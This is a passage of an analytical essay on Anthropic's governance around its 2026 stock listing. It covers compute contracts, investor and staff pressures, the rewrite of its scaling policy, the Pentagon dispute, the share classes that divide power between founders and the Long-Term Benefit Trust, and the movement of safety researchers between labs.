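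Anthropic's models run in other companies' data centres. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up the minimum payments Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out when Anthropic can leave these contracts. Several suppliers also finance Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) lists the shares they bought alongside the November listing. The table combines the three accounts.

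| Supplier | What Anthropic agreed to pay | When Anthropic can leave | What the supplier has put in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it | about $10 billion earlier in 2026 and $10 billion at the listing; up to $10 billion more, with conditions |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it | about $5 billion in 2026, on top of earlier investments; up to $15 billion more as it delivers capacity |
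| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | only after a serious breach, except for capacity Microsoft never delivers | shares bought before and at the listing |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | on 90 days' notice from early 2027, a right SpaceXAI also has | no purchase at the listing |

By the time it went public, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $900 billion, according to Zinner, nearly all of it for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Most of Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If the directors held back a new model for six months and customers moved to a rival, Anthropic would still owe suppliers about $35 billion over that period. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was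 $16.28 billion.

Google can defer some of the money it has promised Anthropic if the company misses revenue targets. Directors who slowed sales for the sake of safety could lose access to that money even if no one at Google meant to punish them.

Anthropic's most exposed computing arrangement is with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, which also builds models that compete with Claude. At full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the bill would be about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that if SpaceXAI gave notice as soon as it could, one agreement would end by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Much of the possible replacement capacity would come later because it depends on suppliers' own financing, buildings and approvals. For part of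 2027, SpaceXAI could therefore threaten Anthropic roughly as Microsoft could threaten OpenAI, though Anthropic would have three months' warning instead of a weekend's.

Anthropic is still in a stronger position than OpenAI was. It buys from several competing companies, so losing one would hurt badly but not stop everything. Mowshowitz put its cash holdings at $131 billion before the listing, which raised about $117 billion more after fees. Together, these would cover about three and a half years of payments at the coming year's rate, even with no revenue.

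After the listing, Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, and each stake was worth more than $200 billion at the first day's closing price. Stakes that large give both companies reason to avoid wrecking Anthropic and to put strong pressure on directors who seem about to do so. As Zinner noted, the existence of the suppliers' contract rights does not show that anyone has used them as pressure.

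### Colson's argument and the Gulf memo

Daniel Colson worries that a company short of capital will compromise, and this could happen even if its investors are not greedy. Anthropic believes it has to train some of the world's best models to do good safety research, so it needs money for computing to pursue its mission. Colson imagined directors who were running out of money asking whether they had to accept some "potential poison pill" to get more. A director who cared only about safety would have to choose between a compromised Anthropic and no Anthropic at all, and might reasonably choose the compromise. If Colson is right, the trustees could elect the most principled directors available and the company might still compromise.

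Amodei made a milder version of this choice in 2025. That July, Wired published parts of a memo in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The year before, the company had turned away Saudi money, and Amodei had argued publicly that democracies needed to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. In the memo he accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it.

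Amodei also saw the danger Colson had described, that investors who might fund the next round gain some soft power even if they ask for nothing in this one. His answer was to find out how much money Anthropic could get without conditions and refuse any conditions that came later. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round that September, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX helped lead another in February 2026.

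The memo supports the first half of Colson's argument, since the need for capital outweighed a principle that Amodei held, but its support for the second half is weaker. Nobody has shown that the Gulf investors got votes, a say over models or any other poison pill. Investors also didn't force anything on the Trust, because Amodei wanted the money and argued for taking it. The trustees' opinion of the decision isn't publicly known.

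Money looks less scarce now than it did when Colson spoke. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Hutcheson (2026) used Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing at the frontier. The listing makes that more convincing, because a company with well over $200 billion does not have to accept the next investor's terms.

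But Anthropic became that rich partly by promising investors rapid growth, and it has committed to spend much more than it raised. In its filing, it told investors that it had to "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. The pressure Colson described now comes less from the next investor than from bills Anthropic has already agreed to pay. The directors can afford one long delay, but if Anthropic moved more slowly than its rivals for years, it would be left with contracts that only fast growth can cover.

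### Whose side the staff would take

Anthropic's employees have more money at stake than OpenAI's did in 2023. OpenAI was then worth about $86 billion, so one millionth of it was worth about $86,000. One millionth of Anthropic was worth about $1.75 million at the close of its first day of trading. Employees other than the co-founders also receive Class E stock, but it has no economic value and carries a vote only on certain limited matters.

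The listing changes how that interest works. OpenAI's staff were waiting for a single sale that the firing had put in doubt, and their best chance of getting paid was to get Altman back. Anthropic's staff can see the price of their shares fall within minutes of a boardroom dispute. But once they are free to sell on the stock market, they no longer need the company's leaders to arrange a sale. Someone who has already sold enough shares to retire is financially free to take a principled position on either side.

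Anthropic's founders have committed to donating 80% of their wealth, the Associated Press reported, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. These pledges probably make employees less selfish about the share price but no less concerned about it. Someone who plans to spend a fortune on preventing disasters has a moral reason to want it to be large, and could sincerely believe that a trustee who halved its value had done harm.

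If the trustees disagreed with the founders and the founders were united, most of the staff would probably side with the founders. Employees work with the founders every day, and many joined because they trusted them. The trustees are part-time outsiders whom most employees have presumably never met. All seven co-founders are still involved, and no rival group inside the company has comparable standing.

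The trustees' best hope of winning staff support would be evidence that employees could check for themselves, which OpenAI's board never gave its staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now offers some of this by committing the company to share its unredacted reports on model risks with employees who have ordinary clearance. Staff can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to impose agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. If the trustees acted over a hidden test result or a plain breach of the policy, a good part of the research staff might support them, and a threat of mass resignation would be less credible. If the dispute were about judgment, such as whether a model was safe enough, the staff would be more likely to split or to trust the people they already knew.

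A threat by staff to leave together also depends on another company being able to hire them. Microsoft could offer jobs to everyone at OpenAI in a weekend, but this would be harder with Anthropic, which employs thousands. Still, only the leading researchers would have to leave for the threat to work, and Google and Microsoft could both hire them.

The staff's power may not last. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI do the work of improving AI. If that plan succeeds, a walkout would be less of a threat, and whoever supplies the computing would have more influence.

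### Dropping the pause commitment

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's public benefit purpose would come if it became costly. But a costly decision would show little about the Trust unless the trustees had disagreed with management.

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary rules on which safeguards it must have before it trains or releases stronger models. Anthropic first published it in September 2023, the month it announced the Trust. Many readers took the early versions as a promise to stop if the safeguards weren't ready, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that promise in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026.

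Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on every developer. It argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it is building an extremely capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In April it clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is right.

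The old promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published through the research centre GovAI, that a footnote had always let Anthropic relax its rules because of what others were doing. At first the footnote covered only an extreme emergency. From October 2024 it applied if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. They also found that the rewrite lowered none of Anthropic's existing safeguards but weakened future ones. For example, protecting its models against theft by governments became a recommendation for the whole industry.

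Both the old and new versions of the policy required the chief executive and a designated safety official to propose changes, and the board to approve them "in consultation with" the Trust. Anthropic therefore had to seek the trustees' advice but did not need their consent. Its public log of policy changes does not record that advice.

Only three trustees were serving at the time. Directors elected by the Trust probably held three of the six filled board seats. If the chief executive could break ties then, as he normally can now, those directors could not have blocked the rewrite alone. But Zinner dates the Trust's right to elect a fourth director to that same month. Trustees who objected strongly could have tried to delay the vote until they had filled the empty seat, and then won the vote. They filled the seat in April, with no public sign that the policy was a reason.

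So the trustees either agreed, or disagreed too mildly to use the power they had. They quite plausibly agreed, because the argument also persuaded some independent readers. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive, reasoning that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause under the old rules. But the trustees would have had little basis for challenging the company's own account. None of the three had made a career of AI safety, while Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, knew the subject far better and is married to Anthropic's president.

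In return, the trustees received some power over Anthropic's risk assessments. Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The trustees can therefore veto the excuse that critics would expect a company racing its competitors to use. In late April, Anthropic also gave them the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, approve the reviewers the company chooses, and receive regular briefings.

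These are the trustees' clearest published powers over models rather than over directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz published in German, described the Trust as able to block important decisions, and the Trust can do so on Risk Reports.

But the veto has two gaps. The safety official who interprets the policy is an Anthropic employee, and could conclude that the comparison with rivals had not played a major part in a decision. The veto also exists only in the policy, which the board can rewrite after consulting the trustees. Anthropic had issued four more versions by July. The Trust's power to elect directors is much better protected, so the veto probably depends on the trustees' willingness to replace directors who removed it. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could also have required the board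 to approve any model above a certain level of capability. That would have given the Trust's directors a regular part in the most important decisions.

### Refusing the Pentagon

In the same week as the rewrite, Anthropic refused to change another set of rules. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei until Friday 27 February to drop the restrictions, and Amodei publicly refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth sanctioned the company under two government supply-chain laws, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reported. Anthropic went to court.

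The contract was worth little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year. The sanctions were more dangerous, because companies that sell to the Pentagon might have had to stop using Claude too. The sanctions do not seem to have done lasting damage to sales, as first-half revenue was up 1,300% on the year before, according to Kahn. But Amodei could not have known that in February, so he took a serious risk in refusing a powerful customer.

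The refusal was also Amodei's own decision, made in his own name. Public benefit status would have helped the directors defend it in court, but an ordinary board could probably have defended it too. There is no public evidence that the trustees pushed for the refusal or had to hold anyone to it. If Amodei had wanted to accept Hegseth's terms, the trustees might have tried to stop him, which would have tested the Trust.

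The same trustees and directors were in place for both February decisions, so the governance structure can't explain why Anthropic gave up one commitment and kept the other within four days. Management's preferences can explain it, because Amodei and his colleagues had come to think the pause commitment was a mistake but still believed in the limits on military use.

The dispute also exposed a kind of pressure that the Trust can do little about. The founders designed the Trust to keep stockholders from pushing the company off course. Trustees can replace directors, but they cannot lift a government sanction. A future board might give in to a sanction, with the trustees' reluctant agreement, for the same reason Colson's directors would accept a bad investor.

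### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but decided against a general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to selected technology companies and other organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release.

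If so, this is the best-known case of trustees taking a position on a particular model, and it fits their role as Kahn described it, advising the company's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks. It also means they learned about the decision early enough to comment. But their encouragement does not show that they could have stopped the leaders, who had their own reasons to be careful. A wave of break-ins using Claude would have been a disaster for the company as well as the victims, and helping large firms fix their software was good publicity.

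Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit the release. It was short of computing power in 2026. Cape Fear Advisors found that when demand exceeded its long-term capacity, Anthropic paid more for short-term computing, at a cost of about $5.0 billion in a single quarter. Offering a large new model to everyone would have added to that demand, so Anthropic gave up less by limiting the release than a company with spare capacity would have.

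The trustees may still have made a small difference, for example by supporting the people inside Anthropic who wanted to wait. Knowing what management had proposed before it spoke to the trustees would help to settle this. Anthropic formalised the trustees' right to regular briefings only at the end of that month, so their part in the Mythos decision probably depended on management choosing to involve them.

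## Who can overrule whom since the 2026 listing

The trustees' advice on a model like Mythos matters more if they can act when management ignores it. Anthropic rewrote the rules on this in autumn 2026, as it prepared to go public. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give Dario Amodei and other co-founders stock with extra votes, to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. Its leaders had never had extra votes. By late September, Anthropic was asking its stockholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The three founders of Palantir, a data-analysis company, also control a special class of stock.

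Anthropic set out the full structure in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. It kept that structure in its 17 November amendment, but moved the creation of the employees' stock from the completion of the sale to just before it. The sale closed on 20 November, by which point investors had bought 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026).

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose.

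| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, the co-founders and other investors | general votes, one per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | yes |
| N | mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | nothing, except where the law requires a vote | same as Class A |
| T | the Trust (one share) | the election and removal of four of the seven directors | none |
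| F | the co-founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | general votes, with 50.1% of the total | none |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | certain limited matters | none |

Founder LLC's members are the two Amodeis, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Chris Olah and Sam McCandlish, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Ben Mann is not a member, though Anthropic still thinks it fair to call him a co-founder, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). So Anthropic selected the seven, and helping to start the company was not enough to get a vote.

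The founders' 50.1% stays the same however much Class A stock Anthropic issues. It understates their votes, because they also own Class A stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion in total, about one and a half times as many as investors bought in the listing. Rijo found in the exhibits that Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities.

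Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, which Lichtenberg counts as about 5% of the company's value. By the same measure, the founders own roughly 10%, and would own about 2% after giving away the 80% they have pledged. A founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over the Class F vote.

Investors usually dislike this kind of gap between votes and money, because people who own 2% of a company bear only 2% of the cost of their mistakes. The gap has an advantage for someone worried about dangerous AI, though, because founders with little to gain from a higher share price have less reason to put it ahead of safety. Trustees are barred from owning equity for the same reason. But the founders have not yet given away most of their stock, and at the offer price of $83, each one's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion.

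### Electing a director the Trust does not choose

The Class A and Class F holders together elect three of the seven directors. Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, hold two of those seats. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of a Reuters story, reported that Anthropic had not yet named the third director in the early copy of the filing that Reuters saw in September.

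Suppose that several large investment funds wanted their own candidate to take Dario Amodei's seat. The members of Founder LLC would first decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes, which takes four people while all seven are members. If they opposed the funds' candidate, the Class F stock's 50.1% of the vote would defeat that candidate even if every other stockholder voted in favor. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote.

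The one exception is that if no majority of the founders can agree, Founder LLC must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. If the Class A votes went 70% for the funds' candidate and 30% for Amodei, for example, the Class F votes would divide the same way and the funds' candidate would win. Seven founders can tie on a yes-or-no question only if somebody abstains, but six could tie with everyone voting. A founder's departure could therefore give the public a real vote for the first time, though the founders' own Class A shares would count in the split.

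The founders' hold on these seats matters in a crisis like OpenAI's, where the directors removed Altman from the board as well as from his job. If the trustees had filled all four of their seats, their directors could outvote the other three and dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. But under Delaware law directors cannot remove another director. Stockholders have to do that, and the founders hold the majority of the votes for his seat. He would still have the right to see the company's records and attend board meetings, where he could argue that his colleagues had made a mistake.

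### Removing a director the Trust chose

A Trust director who annoyed the founders would be in a much safer position. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors. The trustees vote the single Class T share, so removing one of their directors requires only the trustees' decision. The founders' 50.1% does not count in that vote, and Amazon, Google and the public have no part in it.

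The word "generally" allows for exceptions. Under Delaware's default rule, only the class that elected a director can vote to remove that director without cause, but stockholders as a whole can remove any director for cause, meaning something like fraud or serious misconduct. If that default applies at Anthropic, the founders could use their majority to remove a Trust director who had stolen from the company, but not one who had merely voted to delay a model.

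So founders who wanted to remove a Trust director over policy would have to persuade the trustees or change the Trust.

### Changing or ending the Trust

The founders cannot overrule the Trust alone, but they may not need much help. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a month earlier that the employees' stock would break ties on some corporate issues. Popular AI described Class E as carrying votes on "specified protections". These accounts are consistent if the protections include the Trust's powers, and the employees decide when the founders want to change those powers and the trustees don't.

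On this reading, a majority of Founder LLC's members, currently four people, would have to commit the Class F votes to a change that the trustees oppose. The employees would then have to approve it with their Class E votes.

Mowshowitz's summary names the two groups but does not give the share of employees who must agree. That share would matter a lot in an ordinary disagreement, since a rule requiring 85% of the staff would let a determined minority of researchers protect the trustees. It would matter less in a repeat of OpenAI's crisis, when over 90% of employees signed the letter demanding that the directors resign. If Anthropic's staff were that united behind the founders, they would meet almost any threshold.

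Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, thought the structure would be extremely hard to change because several parties would have to agree to any change. That is true in normal times, but the two parties who matter most are also the most likely to agree with each other when a chief executive has just lost his job.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had no vote and could only threaten to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's staff now have a legal way to get a similar result without resigning. If the Trust's directors fired Dario Amodei and most of his co-founders objected, the founders and employees could vote to change the Trust. New or weaker trustees could then replace the directors who had fired him, and he would return as Altman did, but through a process set out in the company's own rules.

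An employee vote to change the Trust is probably better for the company than a walkout. It is worse for the trustees, because OpenAI's directors could at least wait to see whether the staff were bluffing. Employees can vote for a change without giving up a salary or moving to another company, so many who would never have resigned might vote yes.

The employees' vote could also protect the Trust. Before the listing, the staff had no separate vote on it, and a founder group with enough allies among investors could have ignored them. Now the founders have to win over the people who build the models, some of whom joined Anthropic because of its stated concern with safety. If the trustees had evidence that management had hidden a dangerous test result, they would only need to convince enough of the staff to defeat a change to the Trust. A formal vote might give them time to do so, since Delaware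 law would require at least ten days' notice if the vote needed a stockholders' meeting. That is twice as long as OpenAI's crisis lasted.

But Anthropic's managers hire the people who receive Class E stock, and can dismiss them. If they expected a conflict with the trustees, they could not quickly replace thousands of employees, but over several years they could shape the group that would judge the dispute. That group could also become much smaller if AI takes over much of the staff's work, as Anthropic assumes in its business plan.

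### What changed from the 2024 charter

Stein-Perlman's main fear in 2024 was that a few large investors might be able to cancel the Trust. Under that year's charter, a change eventually needed either 85% of all votes or the approval of three groups, two of them made up of outside investors. Those investors could therefore help pass or block a change.

Outside investors have lost most of that power. Their preferred stock had its own group votes, but none of the five current classes is preferred stock. They have also lost the board seat that loops found reserved for preferred stock in September, and the founders now choose who fills all three seats outside the Trust's control. Amazon and Google, whose money worried critics most, hold Class N stock, which has no general vote. If a buyer of that stock gains votes, they come out of the same 49.9%.

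The founders gained the most power. Early in 2026 they could probably block an override, but they would have needed nearly all of the other large stockholders to force one on unwilling trustees. That gave the Trust some protection, since investors and founders might want different things. Now the founders need only the support of the staff, whom they manage, instead of investors.

The override that Morley and colleagues described in 2023 was a way to correct the Trust, an untested institution. The founders and employees can still correct it, and they are better informed than a pension fund would be. But the Trust's directors supervise the founders' and employees' decisions. The Trust is now better protected against a hostile investor but less protected against a popular chief executive.

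The threat that most influenced OpenAI's directors came from staff rather than investors, which makes that trade harder to defend.

### What public stockholders gave up

Because Founder LLC has more than half of the general votes, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, the exchange where its shares trade. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a company's directors to be independent, meaning they don't work for the company or have close business ties to it. It also requires independent directors to set executives' pay and oversee board nominations. A controlled company is exempt from all three requirements, but it must still have an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts.

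The label is a little odd, since the founders control the election of only a minority of the board. The Trust's four directors would probably give Anthropic an independent majority anyway, but that would depend on the trustees' choices, because Nasdaq would not require it. The exemption on pay may matter more. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, and Daniela Amodei $16.4 million, according to the Reuters story. Nasdaq's rules no longer guarantee that people independent of the Amodeis set their pay.

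Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cited data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, as did 41% of all companies that listed that year. Over the previous 45 years the figure was about 10%. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

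Those returns may explain why buyers accepted Anthropic's terms. They do not prove that founder control causes good results, because founders whose companies look most promising are best placed to demand control. The returns measure what stockholders earned, but the public has other reasons to care who controls Anthropic.

The Reuters story also describes a case more directly about safety. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. Shareholder activists had raised such issues at Meta's annual meetings for years, but the company resisted. Mark Zuckerberg's special stock gives him a majority of Meta's votes, so the activists could never outvote him.

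Founder control at Anthropic limits outside stockholders who want more caution as well as those who want faster growth. Its supporters usually picture the second group, but at Meta some outside stockholders demanded more caution. A charity or a group of worried citizens can buy Class A stock, speak at the annual meeting and perhaps meet the $2 million threshold for a lawsuit, but it cannot outvote the founders. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, made the same point about public stockholders in general.

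### Anthropic's reasons, and the replies

Anthropic justifies giving the founders so much power mostly by who they are, describing them in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It told investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even over the long term. As examples of restraint, it cited its limited release of Mythos and its decision not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well but used computing power it wanted for research and safety.

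Spreading control among seven people is safer than giving it all to one. Reuters contrasted Anthropic with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. The other six members of Founder LLC can outvote Dario Amodei, though one is his sister and all have worked closely with him for years. The founders have stayed together for more than five years, and Anthropic presents their unity as a strength, but it also makes them less likely to side with the trustees against him.

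The examples make a weaker case for founder control. Anthropic made both decisions before the founders had any special votes, so its earlier structure was enough to allow them. The founders can still claim that public investors might have punished similar choices after the listing. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burned through billions of dollars. A board facing impatient stockholders with real votes might well find it harder to hold back a profitable model. That is a serious argument for shutting those stockholders out, but it does not explain why the founders need a way to bypass the trustees.

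Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's structure was among the most interesting corporate governance experiments he had seen. He also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Because the founders also hold power, Anthropic is asking the public to rely on the character of its seven founders as well as the five trustees, though each group can partly check the other.

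Frazier also found no explicit rule in the prospectus that would send a decision about releasing a powerful but dangerous model to the board. Popular AI pointed out that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would therefore normally need their four directors to learn about it in time, agree with each other and vote to give the chief executive an order. The trustees can act without the directors by vetoing some Risk Reports, but this veto covers only decisions that depend heavily on what rival companies are doing.

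On paper, OpenAI's overseers now have two direct powers that Anthropic's Trust lacks. Stokel-Walker reported that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors. A safety committee within the foundation can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

OpenAI's weak point is that many of the same people sit on the boards of both its foundation and its commercial company. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, said of such directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, who heads the safety committee, is a director only of the foundation. So is Paul Christiano, who joined its board in September 2026 and can only observe at the commercial company. Christiano was one of Anthropic's first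 trustees. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on its board and own none of its stock, so they are further removed from the company's profits than OpenAI's overseers are, though OpenAI's overseers have more to do.

### When the founders leave

A founder loses his place in Founder LLC if he quits, dies, sells too many shares or is removed for "cause". If the Trust's directors dismissed a chief executive for lying to them, he might lose his vote over the Class F share as well as his job. He might keep the vote if they dismissed him over strategy, so both sides would have a strong reason to fight over the grounds for dismissal.

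As members leave, fewer people hold control. Three must agree when there are five members, but only two when there are three, so two people could come to direct 50.1% of the general votes.

According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share ceases to exist once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. Under the September copy of the filing, as Reuters described it, the founders' successors also counted, and there would be a transition period once two or fewer members were left. If successors count, founder control could outlast the founders' own careers, which would help explain why Mowshowitz expects the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely".

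The founders elect three directors, hold the top executive jobs and can probably overrule the Trust if the staff agree, but the trustees can still choose four directors who disagree with the founders. Popular AI noted that it would be a mistake to add the founders' 50.1% to the Trust's board majority, because they are not shares of the same vote.

Once Class F is gone, ordinary Class A holders will elect the three remaining directors, one vote per share. The Trust's single share has no expiry date, so the trustees will go on choosing a majority of the board, with no founder group beside them. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust will then run the company, which gives more weight to his complaint that the Trust is not an AI safety body. While the founders are there, trustees who lack that expertise can question people who have it. After the founders leave, the trustees would choose their replacements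 and have to judge for themselves whether a candidate understood the danger.

The trustees choose their own successors, so they have time to recruit people who could make that judgement.

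## Whether safety researchers and funders came to rely on Anthropic

Many of the people best placed to make that judgement already work at Anthropic, and some of the best known came from OpenAI. But Anthropic was close to the safety community well before the November 2023 crisis, and some of those ties have loosened since, so the presence of former OpenAI staff doesn't show that the crisis moved the community's trust from one company to the other.

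### Ties that predate the crisis

Dario Amodei, like his sister, had led safety work at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic*. Much of Anthropic's early money also came from people close to the safety community. Jaan Tallinn invested in 2021, as did Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX bought much of the next round, was then one of effective altruism's largest donors. Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was already on Anthropic's board, and Christiano and Robinson were among the first trustees.

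The safety community had relied on OpenAI too. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Some of that confidence had moved to Anthropic by 2021, when its founders left OpenAI and safety-minded donors backed them.

Anthropic had closer financial and formal ties to the safety community before the crisis than it has now. Amazon, Google and other large investors have supplied most of its capital since the crisis, and FTX's bankruptcy managers have sold FTX's stake in the company. No current trustee has made a career of AI safety. If the safety community has moved closer to Anthropic since the crisis, the evidence would have to come from where people work and how they judge Anthropic and OpenAI.

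### Who left OpenAI, and where they went

Jan Leike's move to Anthropic is the one people cite most. He and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned immediately afterwards. Three days later Leike said that "over the past years" safety had lost out to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. On 28 May he announced that he was joining Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024). OpenAI had dissolved his old team by then. He said he would "continue the superalignment mission" at Anthropic, according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024).

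John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August 2024. He said he wanted to focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and to return to hands-on research. He said a lack of support for alignment work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Schulman left Anthropic about six months later.

Fortune (2024) asked in May whether OpenAI's safety team was "gradually being hollowed out", and listed several other departures. The table includes those and three prominent departures from later that year.

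| Person | Left OpenAI | Reason given | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February 2024 | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | became a public critic of OpenAI |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April 2024 | OpenAI fired him, reportedly for leaking information | started an investment firm |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress |
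| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | wanted to pursue a project of his own | co-founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | safety had lost out to products | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | wanted hands-on alignment research | Anthropic until February 2025, then Thinking Machines |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | wanted more independence for policy research | founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI |
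| Lilian Weng | November 2024 | wanted to try something new | co-founded Thinking Machines, an AI company |

Only two of the eight went to Anthropic, and only Leike stayed for long. Three started companies, two set up nonprofits, and Saunders campaigned from outside. None went to a government institute, though Christiano had just left Anthropic's Trust to join one.

This list probably undercounts Anthropic's gains, because it covers only people whose departures made the news. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, OpenAI lost about 14 of its roughly 30 safety researchers in 2024. That is a weak source, but the true number was certainly larger than the few who made headlines. Several less prominent members of Leike's old team, who had worked closely with him, followed him to Anthropic.

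The pattern was much less clear among the senior people most involved in the crisis. Sutskever started his own company, and Murati founded Thinking Machines, which raised about $2 billion in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in January that researchers were leaving her company, at least one of them for OpenAI.

### What the staff-flow figures measure

Figures on movement between the laboratories seem to show a much larger shift. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks technology hiring, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour, as Fortune (2025) also reported.

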